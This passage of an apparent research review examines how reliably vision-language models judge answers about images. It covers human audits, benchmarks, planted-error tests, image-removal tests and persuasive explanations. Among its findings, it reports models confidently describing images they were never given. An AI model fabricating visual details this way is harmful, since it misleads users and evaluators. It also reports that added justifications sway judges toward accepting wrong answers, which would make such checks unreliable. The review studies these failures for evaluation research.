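GPT-4 Turbo reached the same verdict in 80.3% of cases when Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. It showed a negligible preference for longer answers, unlike GPT-4V in the study by Chen and colleagues. However, Chen and colleagues lengthened an answer while keeping its meaning, whereas Ge and colleagues compared answers that differed in both length and content.

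### Human audits in 2026 benchmarks

By 2026, benchmarks commonly relied on automatic judges, and some compared a sample of the judges' verdicts with people's. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that produce business documents. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) tested models that answer with text, images, audio or video. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) used questions with photos from Korean online forums.

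| Audit | Judge | What the judge received | What people did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, text output | Sonnet 4.6 | the text and a rubric | scored 24 outputs | Spearman 0.79 |
| Zhong and colleagues, visual output | Sonnet 4.6 | screenshots and a rubric | scored 24 outputs | Spearman −0.26 |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | the request, its input files, the output and a rubric | marked 1,499 outputs right or wrong, without the rubric | 70.8%, pi 0.41 |
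| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | the question, the response and a checklist, but no image | rated the judge's verdicts on 250 responses | Pearson 0.82 |

The visual outputs in the first audit were files such as slides, spreadsheets and web pages, which a program turned into screenshots. Sonnet 4.6 gave them an average score of 0.49 out of 1, while people gave them 0.67, and the two ranked them in partly opposite orders. With only 24 items, the true correlation between the model's scores and people's could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.60 to 0.16. Even the top of that range is far below the plausible range for text, roughly 0.57 to 0.90, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between visual outputs and text.

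In the audit by Zhong and colleagues, a second judge would not have revealed the disagreement with people, because the two judges agreed closely with each other. When GPT-5.4 rescored 1,428 visual outputs, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with those of Sonnet 4.6. The audit covers the quality of documents rather than the truth of statements about a picture, so it is only indirect evidence about groundedness.

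In the second audit, Gemini 3 Flash graded each criterion in the rubric separately, and an output counted as correct only if it met them all. The judge and the human raters each marked between 50% and 60% of outputs correct. If the pooled share is 55%, Scott's pi works out as follows:

pₑ = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

π = (0.708 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.41

The judge's agreement with people was thus about 41% of the way from chance to perfect. For text outputs alone, raw agreement was almost the same, at 70.9%, but pi was only 0.34 because one verdict was more common for text, making chance agreement more likely. Agreement on images was lowest, at 66.5% with a pi of 0.28. The strict rule for combining criteria explains little of the disagreement, since the best alternative cutoff raised overall agreement only to 73.2%.

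Patel and colleagues also examined a small sample of the disagreements. When the judge rejected an output that people accepted, the main cause was that criteria covering every correct answer are hard to write. Most of the outputs that the judge accepted and people rejected were image or video edits that didn't stay true to the original, even though the judge had the original file to compare them with. The researchers also warn that Gemini 3 Flash graded many outputs from its own model family and may have favored them.

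The third audit found the highest agreement, but its judge, GPT-5 mini, never saw the images. For each question, a language model had turned a forum answer into a checklist of up to five points, which people then corrected. One user asked about a worm-like creature photographed in the sea near Jeju Island. Under the checklist, a response should name the species and explain that it is a snail, not a worm. GPT-5 mini could check this by reading the response, which is much easier than judging an image.

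A checklist, like a reference answer, can't reveal a hallucination about something it doesn't cover. Most of the bad verdicts Choi and colleagues found came from matching keywords without regard to meaning or being too lenient with incomplete responses.

### Benchmarks of labeled pairs

Other benchmarks test the judges directly by having them pick the better of two responses, which people have already labeled as better and worse. Guessing is right half the time. The best known of these benchmarks for images is *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,250 pairs, of which 749 test for hallucinations, 318 test reasoning and 183 come from general requests. The judges saw the image but had no reference answer. They judged each pair five times, with the responses in random order, and the majority verdict counted.

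| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.7% | 34.5% | 58.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's overall accuracy as 65.4%. Several judges did worse than guessing because of how the researchers chose the pairs. For the general and hallucination groups, they had four small VLMs judge a large pool of pairs and kept only those that all four got wrong. These pairs often misled larger models in the same way. People then removed ambiguous or mislabeled pairs, which left 932.

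Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception. GPT-4o mini misjudged 67.9% of pairs with errors about whether an object was present, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of pairs with errors in recognizing something, such as text or a place. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But the reasoning pairs came from a separate process, without filtering by the small models, so the comparison is not fair. Of the two best judges, GPT-4o did slightly better on reasoning than on hallucinations, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The benchmark shows that judges can miss invented objects, but not that perception is their main weakness in general.

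Meta's Multimodal RewardBench, from early 2025, has 5,211 response pairs covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most accurate, at 72% each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17 points higher than it did on VL-RewardBench, so a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the benchmark.

Multimodal RewardBench 2, from December 2025, shows how much newer judges have improved. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% to 75%, depending on the task, and Gemini 3 Pro 75% to 80%. People scored above 90%. Three of the four tasks involve generated or edited images, and the fourth involves reasoning about images, so the results are weaker evidence of how well judges assess ordinary written answers. Gemini 3 Pro is a year old, and the best judges may now do better than these figures.

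### Why the figures differ so much

The choice of pairs has the largest effect on measured accuracy. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same kinds of tasks, the Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time. On pairs selected for difficulty, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 67.2% of the time. Neither figure is a good estimate of accuracy on a chatbot's everyday responses. The 95% figure may be too high because some of the source datasets create the worse response by inserting errors into a good description, which can make the mistakes obvious. The 67.2% figure comes from pairs chosen because other judges had failed on them.

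The correlation between a judge's scores and people's ratings also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. Choi and colleagues drew 50 responses from each fifth of the judge's score range, so very high and very low scores were each as common in their sample as middling ones. This is the opposite of range restriction, and it tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would.

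Measured agreement also depends on whether people label the responses independently or review the judge's verdict. Chen and colleagues did both on ten of their datasets. GPT-4V's comparisons matched the independent labels 68% of the time, but people who were shown its verdicts accepted 79% of them. Reviewers may accept a verdict they would not have reached alone, particularly when the two responses are close. The audit by Choi and colleagues also had people review verdicts, and its 0.82 would probably have been lower if the annotators had graded the responses themselves.

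Some of a judge's agreement with people comes from the text it is given rather than the image. In MLLM-Bench, giving the judge criteria written for each question raised agreement by five points. In the same study, a text-only GPT-4 that received a caption of the image and a list of detected objects, but no criteria, agreed with people 83.0% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, which received the image, did no better without criteria. GPT-4V also kept much of its agreement with people when Chen and colleagues withheld the image, so high agreement doesn't prove that a judge checked the response against the image.

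Most of these labels record which response people preferred overall, which may not depend on groundedness. A judge's accuracy on such pairs therefore doesn't measure how often it detects hallucinations. Measuring that requires responses whose errors are known in advance.

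## Planted errors that vision-language judges miss

To test CLIP scores, researchers planted errors in captions so that they knew in advance what the errors were. FOCUS, a benchmark from April 2026, tests VLM judges the same way.

### The FOCUS benchmark

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) took 600 questions about images from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered them, and people checked the answers. Gemini then rewrote each answer to include a particular type of error. Annotators compared the two versions and sorted the changes into three groups: real errors that should lower the score, harmless edits such as paraphrases, and failed attempts that were too obvious or made no sense.

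The researchers did the same with 750 prompts for image generators, editing the images instead of text. FOCUS has 4,089 edited outputs in total, of which 1,253 are text responses with a planted error and 473 are text responses with a harmless edit. The text errors fall into four categories:

| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 500 | Strawberries on a table become raspberries. |
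| Visual reasoning | 388 | A 25% target on a billboard becomes 20%, and the later sums use the wrong figure. |
| Long-form writing | 187 | A story gives a woman black leather gloves, but her hands are bare in the image. |
| Semantic interpretation | 178 | Bystanders who are leaning away from a conflict instead lean forward to type notes. |

Some of these errors are not hallucinations. In 131 of the visual grounding cases, the altered answer is vaguer or leaves something out, for example by calling an orange tabby cat a "feline". The answer is less useful but still true. Another 56 responses drift from the theme the user asked for, which is a failure to follow instructions.

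### How often the judges failed

Khan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges, all at their highest reasoning setting, and tried several prompts. Even in the plain scoring prompt, they told the judge to check for invented details before giving a grade from 1 to 5. In other versions, they added a general rubric or asked for separate grades on criteria such as trustworthiness, visual grounding and completeness.

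The definition of failure depends on the format. In single-answer scoring, the judge fails if it gives the flawed response the same score as the original. With named criteria, it fails only if every relevant grade stays the same. In pairwise comparison, it fails unless it picks the original as the sole winner. In reference-guided scoring, where the original is the reference, it fails if it gives the flawed response full marks. The table shows failure rates for text responses.

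| Judge | Scoring, plain | Scoring, general rubric | Scoring, named criteria | Comparing, plain | Comparing, named criteria | Scoring with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 36.6% | 27.8% | 13.1% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 44.8% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 47.6% | 24.6% | 22.8% | 14.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.6% | 40.8% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 21.8% |

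The general rubric made every judge worse at scoring, some only slightly. Named criteria lowered the failure rate for scoring, but in comparisons they made a large difference only for Claude. Gemini did best in comparisons, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote both the originals and the errors. The failure rates above 50% in the paper's abstract come from judging generated images. Newer models may miss fewer errors than these four.

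### Harmless edits also change the score

A judge that notices errors should change its score when an edit introduces an error and keep it when the edit is harmless. The table uses published figures to show how often GPT-5.4's score changed in each case.

| Scoring prompt | After a planted error | After a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Named criteria | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Named criteria, each with a rubric | 73.6% | 74.2% |

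Suppose GPT-5.4 uses named criteria to score 100 responses with planted errors and 100 with harmless edits. About 72 scores change in each group. If a score changes, the probability that the edit was an error is therefore 50%, the same as before scoring.

Named criteria therefore made all four judges, including GPT-5.4, more sensitive to any edit without making them better at telling errors from harmless changes. The added sensitivity is probably partly due to the scoring method, which counts a change in any relevant grade. If each of three grades independently had a 30% chance of changing for no good reason, at least one would change in 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of cases. Gemini with the plain prompt separated the two kinds of edit best, changing its score after 67.7% of errors and 56.6% of harmless edits.

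These figures may make the judges look worse than they are. They count any change in score, up or down, but a drop alone may be better evidence of an error. Some edits that the annotators called harmless may also be borderline, since whether a vaguer phrase deserves a lower score is partly a matter of taste.

Pairwise verdicts were even more sensitive to harmless edits. Across all four judges and all pairwise prompts, a harmless edit left the verdict unaffected only 12% to 23% of the time, although the prompts allowed ties. Losing a comparison is therefore weak evidence that a response contains an error. This sensitivity matters little if the goal is to pick one of two responses, because either choice is fine when both are equally good.

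### Which format works best

Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison with named criteria is the most reliable format, followed by reference-guided scoring, with single-answer scoring last. The failure rates can't establish this ranking, because each format has its own definition of failure.

A judge that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would give both versions of a response the same score 20% of the time, a lower failure rate than any of the four real judges achieved in single-answer scoring. When scoring with a reference, it would give full marks to 20% of the flawed responses, which is within the range of the real judges. If it had to choose between the two versions, it would fail 50% of the time, so the real judges' pairwise failure rates of 12% to 16% are clearly better than guessing. We can't tell from the scoring results whether the judges do better than guessing without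 more information about how the scores changed.

A fairer test would count how often each format ranks the original above the flawed version. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4V, and direct comparison beat separate scores by nine points. That supports preferring comparisons, but the difference is smaller than FOCUS suggests. A scale from 1 to 5 also leaves little room to penalize a small error, so a judge may notice one and still give both versions a 4.

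The reference-guided test was unusually easy, because the reference matched the flawed response word for word except for the planted error. When the reference was a newly generated correct answer instead, Gemini's failure rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. References in normal use may differ from a response much more than this.

### Hard errors and the effect of reasoning

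In single-answer scoring, the judges did worst on visual grounding and semantic interpretation. Khan and colleagues attribute this to small mismatches in otherwise fluent text. The visual grounding category also includes the 131 vague or incomplete answers, so its failure rate covers more than missed hallucinations. The judges failed far less often in both categories when they compared two responses, probably because the differing detail is easier to notice when both versions are side by side.

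A higher reasoning setting helped the judges score text responses when they had named criteria and rubrics. In pairwise comparison, however, they generally did better at the low or medium setting. The researchers could not see the models' reasoning and don't know why.

Judges also sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without penalizing it. To find such cases, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the Gemini judge's explanations and decide whether they identified any mistake. Counting these cases as successes improved the results only a little, and more for scoring than for comparisons. Even this gain may be overstated, because an explanation could have criticized something other than the planted error.

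### Videos, charts and medical images

Other planted-error tests show large differences between tasks. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers that help blind and low-vision people understand short videos. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plant 12 types of failure in correct answers, such as calling an unsafe path safe or leaving out an important object. Two researchers checked 200 of the altered answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them.

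The judge had to name the type of failure and could give two answers, so random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9%, and the best open model 24.6%. These figures probably understate how often the judges detected a failure, because a judge that detected one but named the wrong type got no credit.

In a separate test, the judges chose between the original and the flawed answer. GPT-5.4 chose the original in both presentation orders 65.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Omissions were among the hardest failures to name, along with contradictions within the answer and failures to ask the user a necessary question. To detect an omission, a judge has to find something in the video that the answer doesn't mention, rather than check the claims it makes.

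In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in charts instead of text. Gemini 3 Pro picked the better chart in both orders 95.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 53.6%. Guessing would give 25%. Most open models scored below 50%, and several nearly always chose the chart in the same position. The results show that some judges can see small visual differences very well, but the test doesn't measure how well they check a statement against an image. Superficial changes to an image can also inflate a judge's score, according to earlier work that Khan and colleagues cite.

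*CorBenchX* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to plant errors in 26,326 chest X-ray reports, for example by changing "left" to "right". The best of nine models, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a detection accuracy of 50.6%. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) tested older models by pairing clinical text with the wrong medical image. Claude 3.5 detected the mismatch 35.0% of the time and GPT-4o 8.8%.

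Vision-language judges can miss errors because they have trouble reading the image. Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, planted errors in more than 2,200 handwritten solutions to school math problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest correction rate, at 77%. Some models became more accurate when the researchers replaced the handwriting with printed text, so part of their difficulty was reading the solution rather than checking the math.

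### Real errors are harder to find

A planted error may be easier to notice than one a model makes on its own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DetailVerifyBench* with descriptions of 1,000 images, including photos, charts, screenshots and film posters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions, which averaged more than 200 words. Annotators corrected its mistakes, which gave the researchers a set of real errors. The researchers then had another model plant new errors in the corrected descriptions.

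The test included all four judges from FOCUS. Each judge had to copy out every description and mark the wrong words. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of marked words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that are marked).

| Judge | F1 on planted errors | F1 on real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
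| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall recall on planted errors was 0.66, but its recall on real errors was between 0.11 and 0.37 for every type of error, and highest for misread text. Real errors were fairly rare, and about 37% of the original descriptions had none. That makes high precision harder to achieve, but it can't explain the low recall. Claude's low score on planted errors is surprising given its results in FOCUS, and the model may have had trouble with the required output format.

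The most important caution about FOCUS is that its failure rates come from planted errors, and judges may miss considerably more of the hallucinations that strong models produce. One likely reason is that models make mistakes where the image is hard to read, and those parts are also hard for the judge. A planted error can fall anywhere, including on an object that the judge recognizes easily.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence for this explanation. People labeled about 104,000 sentences from VLM-written image descriptions as correct or incorrect, and judges scored each sentence from 0 to 100. A judge that guessed would have an AUC of 0.50 for telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.86 on sentences by LLaVA-NeXT, an older open model, but 0.76 on sentences by GPT-5 and only 0.54 on its own.

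A judge's preference for its own writing can explain only part of that last result, since no other judge scored above 0.62 on Gemini 3 Pro's sentences. Judges also tended to rate sentences near the start of a description as correct, whether or not they were, and even strong judges had trouble detecting wrong counts. As captioning models improve, their remaining errors may be the ones judges are least able to catch.

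### Errors that show in the text

A judge can sometimes detect planted errors from the text alone, as with some of the altered captions used to test CLIP. In CorBenchX, about a quarter of the errors are spelling mistakes, which a judge could find by reading the report. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) swaps a random medical term in a caption, which makes the caption clinically implausible. A judge that rejects such captions may be using medical knowledge rather than reading the scan.

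Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the altered descriptions to GPT-5.2 without the image. They removed any planted error that it detected, told the model planting the errors which clues had revealed them, and repeated the process. Khan and colleagues relied on annotators to reject obvious errors. But 59 of the errors in FOCUS are logical inconsistencies, and a judge could find some of these from the text alone, such as a bridge described as both open and closed.

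In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) found that a model given only the reports did well on their first set of planted errors, so they stopped altering the text. They took two real reports, one that affirmed a finding and one that didn't, and paired each with two sets of scores from an image classifier, one high for that finding and one low. Each report was therefore consistent with one set of scores and inconsistent with the other. A checker given only the report would reach the same verdict both times, so it could be right only half the time. Their checker used classifier scores in place of the image, but the same design would work for a VLM judge, using two images and two responses, each true of only one image.

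## Tests of whether the verdict depends on the image

When two responses differ in ways visible in the text, a judge can agree with people without using the image. To test how much the image matters, researchers remove or change it and check whether the verdicts change. They also keep the image and the answer fixed and add text that argues for the answer.

### Removing the image

In April 2026, Zou and colleagues reported how often six judges picked the response that people preferred, with and without the image. They call the difference the image reliance score:

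image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The response pairs came from MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench. The researchers first corrected labeling errors by hand, so these figures differ from those in the original benchmarks.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
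| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 42.6% |

GPT-4o's image reliance score is 1.0 on the first benchmark and 3.2 on the second. No judge gained more than about four points from the image, and on MLLM-as-a-Judge two did slightly better without it. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may gain more.

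### A preference for the richer answer

Zou and colleagues attribute the small gains to informativeness bias, a tendency to favor the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. To measure this bias, they showed GPT-4o each pair without the image and asked which response was more informative, using the usual judging criteria except accuracy. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, its choices matched people's 91% and 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 and 0.88.

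On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the more informative response in 68% of pairs. They preferred the less informative one in the other 32%, presumably often because the more informative one contained an error. A judge's informativeness bias is its accuracy on the 68% minus its accuracy on the 32%.

| Judge | Accuracy when the richer response is better | Accuracy when the plainer response is better | Informativeness bias |
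|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

When the plainer response was better, every judge did worse than guessing. Overall accuracy hides this because such pairs are in the minority. For GPT-4o, the benchmark's mix gives

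0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% = 66.4%

while an even mix would give

0.50 × 85.3% + 0.50 × 26.3% = 55.8%

A rule that always picked the richer response, without using the image, would score 68% on this benchmark, more than any of these judges. Zou and colleagues consider the even mix closer to real performance. The right mix depends on how often the richer of two responses is the wrong one, which varies with the models being compared.

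Some of the measured bias may come from the judging prompts, which ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy. Labels that wrongly favor the plainer response also inflate the measured bias, but too few of these errors remain after the hand corrections to explain a gap of 59 points.

Richer responses tend to be longer, so the bias could be a preference for length. Zou and colleagues measured length bias with the same subtraction, comparing longer and shorter responses instead of richer and plainer ones. It was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far below their informativeness bias. The team then had GPT-4o pad the shorter response in each pair without adding information, and kept only pairs whose lengths were within five words of each other. Informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so length explains part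 of the bias but not most of it. The padding was repetitive and wordy, which may have given the judges a new reason to reject the plainer response and slightly inflated the remaining bias.

Misperceiving the image doesn't fully explain the judges' mistakes either. When Zou and colleagues asked the original question directly to a judge that had picked the wrong response, it often answered correctly, contradicting its verdict. They give examples but don't report how often this happened.

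### How much the text gives away

A low image reliance score may reflect the benchmark more than the judge. If the text alone predicts most of the labels, even a judge that examines every picture closely will gain little from the images. The 68% rule shows this is a real possibility on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The image mattered more where the text was misleading. Image reliance was consistently higher on pairs where the plainer response was better, and withholding the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points.

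Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found the same problem in benchmarks that test how well models answer questions about images. They ran four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was generally highest for medical ones.

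Guessing accounts for some of that. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 was right 61.5% of the time with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If guessing scores 20%, GPT-5.1 kept 23.8 of its 41.5 points above guessing, or 57%. Models also vary around the average. Counts in the same paper imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% on three of the benchmarks.

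A separate experiment shows more clearly that a model can work out answers from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held out from training, it beat all the large vision-language models they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and options were written.

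The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. Many of those questions may still need the image, because a lucky guess also removes a question. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) even if the text held no clues. Asadi and colleagues argue that accuracy on these benchmarks can't show whether a model used the image, not that models never use images.

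A newer model can depend heavily on the image when the text is not enough to answer the question. *The Cost of Language* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 multiple-choice questions where the paper's method had changed another model's wrong answer to the right one. Gemini agreed with the corrected answer 93.7% of the time with the image and 48.1% without it. The selection of questions probably enlarged this gap, and the two runs also used different settings, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of how much the image contributed.

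### Confident answers about missing images

Accuracy also doesn't reveal whether a model is describing an image it never received. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying them, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When prompts included the kind of instructions evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call these responses mirages. A VLM judge could therefore return a normal-looking verdict, with reasons, even if the image failed to upload.

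The measured gap between a model's accuracy with and without the image also depends on what the model is told about the missing image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they compared.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that mirages have two sources. A model may answer from patterns in the text, or it may construct false visual content internally and answer as if it had seen it. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of two open models, recorded with the image present, to distinguish two kinds of response: those that hardly changed when the image was removed, and those to questions the model wouldn't answer without it. On the activations that pass from layer to layer, linear classifiers were right 57% to 75% of the time on matched questions, where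 guessing would score 50%. On activations from the models' attention components, they reached 81% in one test. The signal was strongest on a radiology benchmark whose questions contain few textual clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two sources as a hypothesis, and the classifiers can't establish what caused a response. If the hypothesis is right, removing textual clues from a benchmark would address only one source.

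### Verdicts that change without changing accuracy

The image reliance score is the difference between two averages, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if a judge is right on 65 of 100 pairs without the image, and adding the image corrects ten wrong verdicts but makes nine right ones wrong, the judge is then right on 66 pairs. Its score is 1, even though 19 verdicts changed.

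In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026), thirteen VLM judges labeled how figurative a phrase such as "kick the bucket" was in each of 200 sentences. Their instructions were to decide from the sentence alone and ignore any image. Adding a picture of the sentence's actual meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. These changes largely cancelled out, so agreement with people stayed almost the same, at 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading one.

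When a judge gave different labels with the two images, only 37% of the differences were toward the meaning that the image showed. Simply having an image in the prompt was enough to change the verdict, so counting changed verdicts also isn't a good test of whether a judge uses what the image shows.

### Editing the image so that the truth changes

A better test changes one relevant detail of the image and checks whether the verdict follows. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, took explanations that contained one false claim about an image and edited the image to make the claim true. In the dog example, the text would say that the sofa is blue, and the edit would turn the red sofa blue. A judge that uses the image should reject the text before the edit and accept it afterward. The researchers define

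verdict grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that follows every edit without reacting to the re-encoding scores 1.

A low score is ambiguous, because the judge may have used the edited image but misread it. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore added a detection test on the original image, in which the judge should score the text with the true claim above the text with the false one. If both claims are equally plausible as text, a judge without access to the image will succeed at most half the time. They ran both tests on nine judges and four datasets. The table shows averages for five of the judges.

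| Judge | Verdict grounding score | Detection on the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Detection was above half in 27 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, so most of these judges were using the image to some extent. But on the two larger datasets, the typical judge followed only about 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, had the highest average verdict grounding score.

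In six combinations, the verdict grounding score was below 0.20 although the detection rate was above 0.5. Khanbayov and Kurban call these false alarms, since someone relying on the verdict grounding score would wrongly conclude that the judge ignores the image. In the clearest case, Llama 3.2 11B detected every planted error in a set of science questions but had a verdict grounding score of 0. That set has only 22 questions, and the researchers note that scores on it could change without crossing the cutoff for a different verdict. Detection rates just above 0.5 are also weak evidence that a judge uses the image, because one judge reached 0.64 when the researchers withheld the images.

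They object to measuring image use by comparing accuracy with and without the image, because a judge may react to the absence of a picture rather than to the loss of what it showed. In their tests, the four proprietary judges changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank, but only 57% when it was replaced by an unrelated one. Four open judges changed theirs less often with the blank image (24%) than with the unrelated one (41%). Together with the 68% rule, these results make Zou and colleagues' description of judges as "nearly blind" too strong. Judges do take in part of the image, but they often give it too little weight relative to the text.

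### Text-only and image-aware judges

Some tasks can't be judged properly without knowing what the image shows. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked models questions along with a blank image or a wrong one, such as an X-ray of a different patient. They counted a response as a mirage if it treated the image as though it supported the question. They needed a judge that could recognize mirages, and compared two judges' verdicts with 420 labels from people who did not know which model had written each response or what the judges had decided.

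| | Text-only judge | Image-aware judge |
|---|---|---|
| What it received | the response | the question, the response and a caption of the image shown |
| Cohen's kappa with people | 0.468 | 0.628 |
| Share of real mirages it flagged | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| Share of its flags that were real mirages | 48.3% | 60.4% |

Both judges caught nearly all the mirages, but the text-only judge raised more false alarms. It counts a confident description of the wrong image as a mirage because it can't check whether the description is correct. For models without the researchers' training, estimates of the mirage rate ranged from 70% to 98% with the text-only judge and from 45% to 88% with the image-aware judge. Even the image-aware judge was wrong in about 40% of the cases it flagged, so both ranges are probably too high.

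The comparison doesn't isolate how much image information helps, because the text-only judge was GPT-4o mini with an older prompt and the image-aware judge was GPT-5.5. The image-aware judge also used captions instead of the pictures. When given the pictures themselves, it reached the same verdict as it had with captions on 97.9% of 12,000 responses. A caption is probably enough to tell whether a picture is blank or shows the wrong subject, but not to check every detail.

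### Adding an explanation to a fixed answer

If judges give the text too much weight, adding persuasive text should change their verdicts even when the image and the answer stay the same. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called JUPE. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to induce hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges received each image, question and answer, but no reference answer, and labeled the answer definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. The researchers counted either "incorrect" label as a rejection.

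Each judge saw every answer alone and with several kinds of explanation, including the reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with the answer and a plain justification that it wrote afterward. For a question about which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest income, the justification describes where the lowest lines end and names the country just above the bottom one.

| Average of 14 judges | Answer alone | With plain justification | With reasoning trace |
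|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

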